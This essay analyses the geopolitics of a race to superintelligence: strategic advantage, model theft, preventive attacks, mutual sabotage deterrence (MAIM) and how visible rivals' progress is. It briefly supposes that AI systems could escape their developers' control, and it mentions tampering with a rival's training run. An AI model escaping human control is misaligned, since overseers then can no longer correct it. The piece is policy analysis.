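A rival that can't match the leader's research may be able to steal the result by copying the model's weights, which may have cost the leader billions of dollars to produce. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level 2 or 3 in 2025 and thought the companies were very unlikely to reach level 4 or 5 within months.

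Rivals can also imitate a model without breaking in. In distillation, a developer asks a leading model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is one reason catching up tends to be easier than pushing ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a rival might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres to stop it from pulling further ahead, though such an attack might not work.

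A country that stole the leader's AI model would still have to run it on its own chips. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a country's power in an automated economy would depend on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. If the United States had six times as much computing power as China, China could steal the best American model and still run only about a sixth as many copies. Those copies might be enough for China to design better submarines or find security flaws in its own networks, but it would be slower at anything that needed a large AI workforce.

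A stolen model would also go out of date. If progress were ten times faster than before, a model stolen two months ago would be behind by what used to be 20 months of progress. The thief could use it to improve its own research, but might have to keep stealing newer models to stay close. Keeping models secure for even half a year could therefore matter more during an intelligence explosion than it does now.

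The leader needs to stay ahead only until it has used its technical lead. If it disarmed every rival and could then inspect their laboratories and data centres, their spies would be much less useful. But that would require lasting control over other countries, which American planners in 1948 did not think they could impose on the Soviet Union. AI might make the surveillance easier, though the leader would still need people or machines on the ground to enforce its orders.

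### Putting the conditions together

If each of the four conditions for a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) has an independent 50% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. The 50% figures are only placeholders, and 50% looks too high for preventing retaliation by Russia or China unless progress becomes far faster than it is now.

The four conditions are not independent, because a very fast intelligence explosion would make all of them more likely. It would widen the gap, speed up weapons design, leave rivals less time to protect their nuclear forces and make stolen models obsolete sooner. Suppose a fast and a slow future are equally likely, and each condition has an 80% chance of holding in the fast one and a 20% chance in the slow one. Each condition still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all four hold is about 21%, compared with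 about 6% if they were independent. Almost all of that 21% comes from the fast future.

Other links between the conditions push the figure down. If the leader had a 50% chance of losing control of its AI in the fast future, the 21% would fall to about 10%. Rivals will also try harder to steal the models, hide their weapons or stop the programme as the lead looks more decisive. Multiplying the probabilities of the four conditions as if they were independent can therefore give a figure that is too high or too low. Most of the disagreement about a DSA is about how likely a fast intelligence explosion is and whether anyone could control it.

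### Economic dominance without disarmament

A leader could dominate the world economy without being able to find its rivals' submarines or otherwise disarm them. If its AI could do most office work and research more cheaply than people could, its companies might take over the most profitable industries everywhere. It could then refuse to sell its best AI or chips to rivals, who would fall further behind. The lead would have to be large and lasting, and the leader would have to succeed in turning it into economic power.

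Wealth gives much less control over a nuclear-armed state than it once gave over weaker countries. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy but is fairly safe from invasion because it could retaliate with nuclear weapons. He compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The poorer side can win if it cares more about the outcome, as it usually will when its own territory or government is at stake.

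The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, as Winter-Levy points out, and the United States still can't force Russia to give way on matters it considers vital. Pruet and colleagues cite a model by Epoch AI in which AI doubles the world's economic productivity in three years if AGI needs a training run no more than 2,500 times larger than the largest so far. If one country's economy doubled every three years while a rival that started at the same size grew 3% a year, the first country's economy would take about 13 years to reach 15 times the size of its rival's, roughly the advantage the United States has over Russia now.

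Nuclear weapons protect a poor state less well against economic exclusion than against invasion. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war if foreign troops are approaching its capital, but hardly anyone would believe the same threat over a refusal to sell it chips. The leading state could also use its wealth to take marginal territory, buy allies or subsidise friendly governments, while avoiding the interests its rival would risk nuclear war to defend.

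Over time, economic dominance might even make it easier for a state to disarm its rivals' nuclear forces. A state many times richer than its rivals could pay for satellites, underwater drones and interceptors that nobody can afford today. Its rivals would see much of this being built and would have years to respond, unlike in a sudden intelligence explosion. But their economies would be much smaller, and keeping their nuclear forces safe would take up a growing share of their resources.

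## Would the leader or the laggard have more reason to strike?

Governments may have to decide whether to attack a rival's AI programme before anyone knows if AI can bring lasting dominance, so their decision will depend on beliefs about AI that may be wrong. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask when such beliefs might lead to war.

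Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, think the risk of preventive attack depends on four variables: the shift in power a government expects, how well preventive action would work, what the government would lose by taking it, and whether the government thinks conflict with this particular rival is inevitable. The last variable is why the United States might fear AGI in China but not in Britain.

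After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's, though they judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They reach the same conclusions in their revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Their estimate of the probability rests on judgement because no state is known to have attacked another's AI programme to stop it getting ahead.

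### How much would a laggard risk?

Fearon's condition for preventive war, δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)², also covers a laggard in AI if we treat the leader as the rising state. Suppose the two sides are equally strong today, so the leader's chance of winning a war, p1, is 0.5. Its chance in the next period, p2, is 0.95 if AI proves decisive and 0.5 if not. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the total value at stake is 10.

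For a laggard that is certain AI will be decisive, the left side is 0.355, and the inequality favours war up to a cost of 35.5. That figure can't be taken literally, because it is more than three times everything at stake and would require the leader to take 4.5 times the whole prize in every later period.

If the leader can take no more than the whole prize, the most it can offer to avoid an attack is everything for one period, which is worth 1 to the laggard. After that, the laggard gets nothing. Attacking is worth 5 − c to the laggard, where c is its cost of war, so it attacks only if c is less than 4, or 40% of everything at stake. The table shows how this limit falls as the laggard becomes less sure about AI.

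| Laggard's belief that AI will be decisive | Highest cost of war, from the inequality | Highest cost of war, if the leader can take at most the whole prize |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35.5 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 15.3 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Below about 12% | No cost is low enough | No cost is low enough |

If the chance that AI proves decisive is below about 12%, the laggard would keep the peace even if war did it no harm. Attacking would then be worth 5, while peace would be worth up to 5.5 if AI was not decisive and 1.45 if it was. At a 12% chance, peace is worth about 5 on average.

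A nuclear war would presumably destroy far more than 40% of what most governments value. On these numbers, even a laggard that was certain about AI should not start a war it expected to turn nuclear. To justify attacking, it would have to believe it could keep the fighting limited.

The laggard also gains less from a limited strike than from the outright victory in the model, because bombing data centres may only postpone the leader's breakthrough. If the delay lasted two periods, and the laggard kept half the prize in each instead of nothing, the delay would be worth about 0.86 to it today. If the strike's only downside were a chance of nuclear war, and such a war meant a loss of 10 for the laggard, it could accept a risk of war of up to 8.6%. A laggard that put the chance of decisive AI at only 20% could accept no more than 1.7%.

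The model leaves out the laggard's other choices, such as stealing the leader's AI models or speeding up its own research. It assumes that a stronger leader would demand as much as it could get, that the leader cannot lose control of its AI, and that the laggard knows exactly when power will shift. A real government might not know whether it had three months or three years. The probabilities are invented, so the particular limits matter less than how quickly they fall as doubt grows.

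### Could the laggard keep the war limited?

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual case for racing to superintelligence is also a case for attacking whoever is winning the race. They start from two assumptions that the case for an American race depends on. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The other is that governments are rational, know this, and care most about their own survival. If both are true, China and Russia should see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their existence.

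The paper describes three ways a state might race without much risk of being attacked. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but that would contradict the second assumption. It might keep the project secret, which is probably impossible at the scale required. Or its rivals might believe they could still win. A laggard six or seven months behind could plausibly believe that today, so a close race may be safer in this respect than one in which the leader is pulling away.

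Katzke and Futerman think a laggard might attack data centres and chip plants with hacking, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to destroy enough to erase the leader's advantage without provoking a full nuclear response. They call this pre-emptive, but it would be preventive unless the leader was about to attack. The attack would have to come before the leader had superintelligence, because afterwards the laggard might no longer be able to deter anyone.

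The laggard has some reason to hope for a limited war, because the leader has a strong reason not to escalate while the laggard's nuclear weapons still work. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists three conditions for Chinese sabotage to stop an American project. China would have to expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, it would have to act on that expectation, and the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war. The third condition is the hardest to believe if the attack killed Americans at home. Japan also hoped for a limited war in 1941, but its attack on Pearl Harbor made one impossible. A cyberattack that killed nobody would make it easier for the leader to back down.

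Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a laggard would attack at all. Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and officials with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over work that looks harmless. Unlike a reactor built in secret in the desert, which looks like a weapons project, a data centre looks much the same whether its chips are running a shopping site or designing a better AI.

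But Rendall and colleagues don't rule it out. They point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and think a state might take the same risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if a rival's AI were clearly in the middle of an intelligence explosion. The crisis is better evidence that a state would risk war than that it would attack. President Kennedy had photographs of the missiles and advisers who wanted to bomb them, but he chose a naval blockade and a private deal.

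A war between the two countries is easier to imagine because it could start over Taiwan rather than with an attack on an AI programme. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. Each side might also be overconfident of winning, because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, and one side may have secretly broken into the other's networks.

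### A leader that fears being overtaken

A leader that expects to lose its lead is the declining state in Fearon's model. If the United States were certain that China would overtake it and that AI would be decisive, it too might accept a costly war. CNAS, a think tank, suggests that Washington should be ready to consider even strikes on Chinese data centres if China made a surprise breakthrough.

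The United States currently has less reason to attack out of fear of being overtaken than China has out of fear of American dominance. The leader can try to stay ahead by spending more, protecting its models from theft, or keeping chips from its rival. Short of sabotage, the laggard's only comparable way to slow the leader is to cut off minerals. The leader is also less likely to be surprised, because it has usually reached each level of capability first and knows roughly how hard the next one is.

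The fear may also rest on a mistaken view of the rival. According to Rendall and colleagues, China does not obviously talk or behave in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story of such a race. Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they benefit if Washington believes the story. However, public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme, and China may start racing if it keeps hearing that the race is already under way.

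### A leader that could disable its rivals

If the leader gets AGI first, it could attack to preserve its monopoly. Burdette and Demelash consider this the more likely kind of attack, and their four variables suggest some reasons. The leader would know what its system could do, so it would no longer have to guess at the shift in power. AI might help it find weaknesses in a rival's networks, which would make an attack more effective. Attacking might also be less dangerous for the leader if AI gave it some protection against retaliation. And if rivals were six months behind, the leader would have about that long to decide.

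The American atomic monopoly shows that a leader may not strike even when it knows what its weapon can do and expects to lose its monopoly. The United States held back largely because an attack would have greatly endangered Western Europe. A leader with an AGI monopoly would decide differently only if it could disable its rivals at much lower risk.

Even a leader with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives several reasons why a group of people might hold back where an AI would not. People usually value a second fortune less than the first, so they won't gamble a comfortable position for a chance at everything. Many also follow moral rules that forbid some acts however useful the result. And they may not be sure that their advantage is decisive, and a failed attempt could ruin them.

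Bostrom's other reason is that anyone who joins a plot to seize power has to worry about being a victim of the next one. If 60 people out of 100 could seize power and shut out the other 40, then 35 of the 60 could shut out the other 25, and 20 of those 35 could shut out the remaining 15. An American general or company executive might have the same worry about helping a president disable every foreign rival, since the president could use the same AI at home.

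These reasons would deter an attack motivated by greed more than one motivated by fear. A government content with what it has may still attack if it expects a hostile rival to have the same AI in six months, because it would then have to act to keep what it has. Uncertainty about whether the advantage is decisive would also restrain this government, as would distrust among its own people.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build a lead large enough that it can slow down to work on safety and still stay ahead. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume China would let this happen. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate China into accepting its safety rules or disarm it and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. Their objection is a good one, because any lead big enough to make the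 leader feel safe would also frighten the laggard.

Before anyone has AGI, the laggard has the stronger motive to strike because it stands to lose more by waiting, but it would be attacking a nuclear power on the basis of a guess. Once the leader has AGI, it may have much better means of attack. Burdette and Demelash are probably right that the leader is more likely to attack, provided that AGI reduces the danger of retaliation. Otherwise, neither side has a good reason to attack.

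### Fear of a disaster

States might also attack because they think a rival's AI will escape human control. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) shows why a state might expect its rival to deploy an AI that both know to be dangerous. The title uses "preemption" in the economic sense of moving before a competitor, not attacking one.

David Tan models two players who are already racing and must decide when to deploy. The winner takes nearly everything, but a disaster would hurt both equally, whoever caused it. In a simplified example with invented numbers, deploying first reduces a player's payoff by 20 but adds 100 if the AI works. There is a 30% chance that it instead causes a disaster, which reduces each player's payoff by D. Deploying first is then worth 70 − 20 − 0.3D. Waiting while the rival deploys is worth −0.3D, because second place brings no gain but the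 same risk of disaster.

Deploying is worth 50 more than waiting, however large D is. If D is 1,000, deploying is worth −250 and waiting is worth −300. If D is 10,000, the figures are −2,950 and −3,000. Each side does better by deploying, though both would be far better off if neither did. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". The region grows as the disaster gets worse, because more deployments then have a negative value, while the reason to go first stays the same. He concludes that smaller accidents would not stop the race either, since the winner would still take everything.

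The result depends on each player expecting the other to deploy if it waits. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which states choose whether to race at all, and a large enough danger can make mutual restraint stable. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) similarly finds that risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. The threat of a larger disaster may therefore help prevent a race but do little to stop one that has begun.

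Sharing the prize can also remove the pressure in Tan's model. In the simplified example, the advantage of going first disappears if the winner has to give the loser about 36% of the gain. This raises the commitment problem again, because the loser would have to believe that the winner would share it.

Tan's players decide only when to deploy. If one of them could also attack, the size of the disaster would matter again, because an attack might prevent it. Suppose an attack costs 200 and has a 50% chance of stopping the rival for good, and that the attacker then doesn't deploy. If D is 1,000, attacking is worth −350, worse than deploying. If D is 10,000, attacking is worth −1,700, better than the −2,950 from deploying. A government that expected an extreme disaster might therefore choose an attack that was as likely to fail as to succeed.

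Either side might attack because it fears that the other's work is unsafe, even if it doesn't think the other wants to harm it. A laggard might fear that the leader is moving too fast to control what it builds, and a leader might fear that a laggard in a hurry is skipping safety checks. But a government that attacked for this reason would also have to stop its own dangerous work, or the risk would remain after the war.

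Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about avoiding the race. They describe it as a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that nobody race and races only because it expects others to. In the simplified example, too, both sides get 0 if neither deploys, and if the disaster is bad enough, that is better than any other outcome. Each would then have reason to wait if it could check that the other was waiting.

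### Would faster progress make an attack less likely?

In the opening essay of the RAND volume she wrote with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when nobody knows what rivals have or what they intend. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks moving quickly towards AGI could be safer, because a longer period of uncertainty leaves more chances to miscalculate.

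Kreps assumes that governments could see roughly how well each other's AI systems perform and how much computing power goes into training them. She also expects AGI to help in a crisis, because governments could use it to simulate how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions. They might also be less likely to misread each other if their systems made similar forecasts.

Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, argues in the same volume that the race itself is the danger. Competition gives companies and governments a reason to cut corners on safety, and he thinks this has already begun. AI companies used to hold some finished models back for months, but outside testers now often get only days or weeks to test a model. During the Cold War, the two sides took years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and set up channels of communication, whereas AI could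 change the military balance within weeks or months. If a state thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons, it might feel it had to strike first, even with incomplete information.

Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because their forecasts differ. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a very long period of uncertainty, so shortening that period looks attractive. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is roughly right, the period is already short, and shortening it further would mostly reduce the time to prepare.

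Most of the benefit Kreps describes comes from openness, which a race tends to reduce because a company or government trying to win has good reason to hide its methods and best results. Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. She hopes rivals could take small steps that each side can check, which seems possible for the size of data centres but much harder for research ideas.

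Her argument also has a problem that more openness would not solve. Clear information prevents war if it shows that AI is not decisive, or that the rival is far from having it. If it shows that AI is decisive and the rival is close to having it, it strengthens the case for attack. In the earlier example, a laggard that went from believing there was a 20% chance that AI is decisive to being certain of it would accept a war almost three times as costly. Better forecasts also don't solve the commitment problem, because they can't make a leader's promises binding.

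Uncertainty might strengthen the pressure for preventive action, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while the danger is vague and distant, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of the study by Burdette and Demelash. The second effect has probably been stronger so far.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) that telling officials how powerful AI might become could make them more willing to attack, but that keeping them in the dark seems crazy. Government advisers can ease this dilemma by explaining the doubts along with the dangers. An official who learns that AI might be decisive should also learn how many things would have to go right for the leader, and that an attack might gain only a short delay.

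### What war games can show

Since no state has faced this decision, some researchers have asked people to act it out. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a participant describes one such game, which Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran in Washington in the autumn of 2025. A bipartisan group of political staffers and China specialists played senior Chinese generals during a crisis over Taiwan in May 2026. In the scenario, American ships began patrolling with the Taiwanese navy, and Chinese intelligence suggested that President Trump was about to declare an alliance with Taiwan and base troops there. The participant writes that the two countries were "on the brink of all-out war".

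That outcome is not evidence that real governments would come so close to war. The game's designers scripted the American moves, so they chose how quickly the crisis grew. The players were Americans guessing how Chinese generals would think. The Paris simulation also depended on its designers' assumptions.

Games like these are better at showing players a problem they hadn't considered. The Hoover Institution also held a public discussion in October 2025 on how an AI race might affect crises between the United States and China. The speakers considered how AI might calm a crisis as well as worsen one.

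To estimate how often players attack, researchers would have to run the same game many times. Even if ten games ended without an attack, the true rate among such players could be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. A more useful experiment would give half the teams a report that AI will soon be decisive and the other half a report that it probably won't, then compare how many attack. That could test whether belief in decisive AI makes people more willing to use force. It couldn't show what a president would do, because players don't expect to die if the other side retaliates.

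## Could a rival's AI programme be disabled?

To disable a rival's AI programme, a government would have to find the parts that mattered, destroy enough of them, and stop the rival from continuing elsewhere. Israel did all this in Syria by bombing one building, which housed a secret nuclear reactor. An AI programme is easier to find than a secret reactor but probably harder to stop.

### How AI targets differ from nuclear ones

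Large data centres are hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that they give off so much heat that a developer could not easily bury them the way Iran buried its enrichment plant at Fordow. But an attacker who finds a data centre still can't see what its chips are doing. Chips are also weaker evidence of the owner's intentions than uranium enriched to 90%, which has few peaceful uses, because the same chips can train a dangerous model one week and answer customers' questions the next.

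Iran had three enrichment plants known to be working when the bombing began in 2025. By contrast, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that stopping AI work in the United States or China would mean hitting hundreds of targets, which neither country could do to the other without nuclear weapons. The number of targets depends on the attacker's aim. An attack on a single site might be enough to ruin one training run, but cutting American computing power to China's level in 2025 would have meant destroying roughly four-fifths of it.

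Chip production is much more concentrated than data centres are, since TSMC's plants in Taiwan make nearly all the best chips. Attacking those plants would mean attacking Taiwan, and it would not destroy the chips already in use.

A new American data centre takes about two years to go from approval to running chips, which is longer than Iran needed to replace the centrifuges it lost to Stuxnet. But a government in a hurry could move chips from advertising or shopping sites to the AI project, and no similar reserve exists for centrifuges. China would find recovery harder than the United States because American export controls limit its supply of chips and it makes few of its own. The United States, as the leader, could therefore do more lasting damage to China's programme than China could do to the American one, at least while Taiwan's chip plants are working.

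Knowledge survives an attack on either a nuclear or an AI programme, but an AI developer can also save its product. Bombed uranium is gone or buried, and the owner has to enrich more. A trained model is a file, so a developer that keeps copies at several sites won't lose it if one site is destroyed. Unfinished work is fairly safe too. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. An attack on data centres would mostly reduce the rival's future computing power.

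Civilians would also notice the loss of a data centre much sooner than the loss of an enrichment plant, because the companies that train AI models often rent computing to banks, hospitals and government offices, sometimes from the same sites. An attack on the power supply could affect everyone on the same part of the grid.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The war with Iran provided early evidence of the damage drones can do to commercial data centres. At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another came down close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from putting out fires.

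Amazon divides its data centres in the Emirates into three separate groups, so that customers can keep working if a fire or power cut disables one group. The strikes badly impaired two of the three at once, and banks, payment apps and delivery apps in the Gulf had outages. Amazon urged customers to move their work to other parts of the world and warned that repairs would take a long time.

These precautions protect well against accidents, which rarely happen in two places on the same day, but much less well against an enemy who chooses which places to hit. Iran is far behind in AI, and it did this damage with weapons that cost a tiny fraction of the price of a data centre, so a country that is behind doesn't need advanced AI to damage a leader's computing.

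But there is no sign that the strikes delayed any frontier AI model. The damaged sites mainly served businesses in the region, and American developers train their leading models mostly in the United States, far beyond the range of Iran's drones. To slow one of those developers, an attacker would have to hit many sites inside a nuclear-armed country and keep hitting them as the owners repaired them. The Allies could repeatedly attack a heavy water plant in Norway only because they were already at war with Germany.

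### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace between states racing towards superintelligence. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age. A state that built superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it kept control of it, and could endanger them just as badly if it lost control, so rivals would have reason to disable the project in either case. If every government expected this, none would make an open bid for dominance.

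The proposed attacks form an escalation ladder. A state would begin by spying on its rival, then secretly sabotage training runs. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly gives the rival a chance to back down. MIRI adds that it also lets the attacker find out whether the milder steps are enough, which nobody knows in advance.

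Hendrycks and his co-authors describe MAIM as close to the existing state of affairs and say it would need no treaty to begin. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence services already spy on foreign AI companies, and that military hackers prepare attacks on rivals' computers even when little is at stake. They add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that fixing it would take time and money the companies would rather spend on staying ahead.

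All this shows that states could sabotage each other's projects, but not that they would. MIRI asks why, apart from export controls, nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. Secret sabotage may have gone unreported, or governments may not yet believe that AI threatens their survival. If they don't yet believe it, the deterrent that supposedly exists already will appear only when officials become frightened, and they will have little time to agree on rules.

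To make MAIM more stable, its supporters want governments to say which projects would provoke them and to discuss those limits regularly. They also want data centres to be far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and developers to avoid fortifying them in ways that would alarm rivals. Inspections, perhaps with the help of AI, would later replace some of the spying. Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect MAIM to last as long as nuclear deterrence has, but they hope it would hold for some years, until states could move to a system they can verify better.

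MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Under MAD, neither side gains by striking first because the other can retaliate. An attack under MAIM would be preventive, since it comes before the rival has done any harm. Mazarr objects that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first with impunity.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and see it as an advantage, because a state can expect sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. In September 2025, three months after the first American bombing of Iran's nuclear programme, they compared MAIM to American action against that programme. The comparison now weakens their case, because the bombing gained little time, left inspectors knowing less and did not prevent a much larger war. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, unlike the United States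 and China.

### Can rivals see each other's progress?

A state that plans to sabotage dangerous projects has to know which ones are dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives several reasons why it might not. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much and cannot be photographed. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model it had trained fairly cheaply. Each country also has many laboratories to watch, some with several sites. Spying on a rival's progress also looks much like stealing its methods, so monitoring could worsen relations.

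Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that it is racing ahead, and attacks, when China was only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. In the opposite case, American spies miss a new kind of model and China gets superintelligence first.

False alarms would be a serious problem even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival has begun a dangerous project. Suppose also that spies would detect 90% of real projects and would raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. After an alarm, the chance that a project exists is only about 32%, because years without a project are much more common than years with one. A government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about twice as often as it was right.

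Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence. They think MAIM would reduce the danger by giving states a reason to accept inspections that they would otherwise be slow to accept. They are right that frightened governments might attack on bad information even without MAIM. But a government that has promised to sabotage certain projects needs better information than one that has not, because it has to act on what it believes.

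MIRI finds the argument about inspections circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to admit inspectors, but without inspectors the threatening state may not know when to carry out the threat. It could threaten something unrelated to AI instead, but the rival might well treat that as blackmail. Arms control overcame a similar difficulty during the Cold War, when satellites allowed the Americans and the Soviets to count each other's missile silos years before either accepted inspectors on its soil. Satellites may also be able to measure the size of data centres, but they cannot observe the research inside.

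### Where would the line be?

The clearest limit that supporters of MAIM propose is on what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research with no human involvement. This process could start an intelligence explosion. The limit would still allow people to use AI as an assistant.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that any such limit would hold, because a developer could approach it gradually. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but an AI company can give its systems slightly more of the research each month without any obvious change. Rivals would struggle to tell when the systems had gone from helping with the research to automating it.

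MIRI adds that developers can't predict what a new model will be good at. A model trained to write ordinary software may prove good at AI research, and developers can improve it further after training. A ban on dangerous abilities would therefore have to cover much ordinary AI work. The time between a permitted use and a dangerous one might also be very short.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can be vague and still work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Similarly, Oscar Delaney writes in an essay for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the uncertainty still makes it more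 careful.

Both cases show that a precise limit isn't always necessary, but they involve acts that the other side would notice within minutes. A vague threat against something gradual and mostly hidden is much weaker, because a developer can hope to go unnoticed and can plausibly deny the activity if somebody notices. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "AGI" would be too empty a threshold to be useful.

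How well any limit works also depends on how fast AI improves once it is doing the research. If it goes from recursion to superintelligence in days or weeks, rivals may find out too late. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time at months to years, which would give rivals time to act. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through a long series of small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would give one country control over the rest. On his view, there would be little reason to attack. MAIM fits best between these extremes, when progress is fast enough to frighten a rival but still leaves it time to respond.

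MIRI would move the limit to a much earlier point, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Governments could then detect violations more easily and would have more time to react. But the limit would also hold back AI that nobody considers dangerous, and the United States would have to accept it while it was ahead.

### Would sabotage buy enough time?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that the threat of sabotage may not deter a determined government. Such a government loses its project whether it gives in or refuses and its rivals attack, so it may as well continue.

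Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 100 if it succeeds, and that giving up is worth nothing. If sabotage would stop the project 80% of the time, going ahead still has an expected value of 20 − 10 = 10. The threat deters only if sabotage would work more than 90% of the time. MIRI doubts that sabotage could come close to that rate. In the exercises Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other in secret, and both programmes continued at a slower pace. He admits that the sample is small. He also notes that even Stuxnet missed most of the centrifuges within its reach.

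Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it never stops a project. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money and effort on protection, which leaves less for research. If protection raised the cost in the example from 10 to 30, sabotage would have to work only a little more than 70% of the time to deter. Refusing inspections and fortifying data centres would also reveal the state's intentions, and its rivals could then consider stronger measures with more confidence.

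This is a good reply, but much of its force comes from the stronger measures. If the rival also inflicted losses of 50 whenever its sabotage succeeded, then at the original cost and an 80% success rate, going ahead would be worth −30. MIRI expects MAIM to drift from blocking the project to punishing the country that runs it. Punishment would deter more effectively and be considerably more dangerous.

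The example assumes that successful sabotage ends the project, but in practice it would probably only delay it. How much a delay matters depends on how far apart the two sides are. A laggard six or seven months behind could draw level if an attack set the leader back half a year and nobody attacked the laggard. If both sides lost half a year, the leader would still be ahead. Everyone would then have more time to make AI safe or to negotiate, which may be the best argument for mutual sabotage, but both sides could also use that time to prepare better attacks.

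Sabotage could also work by making a government distrust its own models. IAPS suggests that China might tamper with an American training run, or merely claim to have done so, and that the United States might then hesitate to use the model for military purposes. The claim would take almost no effort to make. The tactic's main weakness is that the Americans could retrain the model or test it until they were satisfied, though they would lose time doing so.

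### Could two nuclear powers keep the fighting limited?

Wildeford and Delaney's most serious objection is that the victim of sabotage could deter it. The 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, and a missile attack on American soil would be far more provocative than hacking. Chinese leaders might decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. If American leaders expected this, they would ignore the threat of sabotage and continue their AI programme.

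Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear that governments threatening each other's AI programmes might start a war over very weak evidence. Each would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", a phrase Mazarr quotes from their earlier essay. The three also point out that a state that reached superintelligence unharmed might be able to block any later attack, so its rivals would have to act early, when they knew least. Arnold adds that a state close to success has a reason to attack any rival that might try to stop it, because it fears being struck first.

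Hendrycks and Khoja repeat that these dangers come from the race itself. Without an agreed escalation ladder, they argue, a country such as Russia, with a weak AI industry and a large nuclear arsenal, might go straight to war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting the leader's models. A ladder would give it other options. They also expect opinion to change. Hardly anyone in 1930 would have believed that threatening to destroy whole countries could keep the peace, and attacks on AI projects may likewise come to seem more acceptable as officials understand the stakes.

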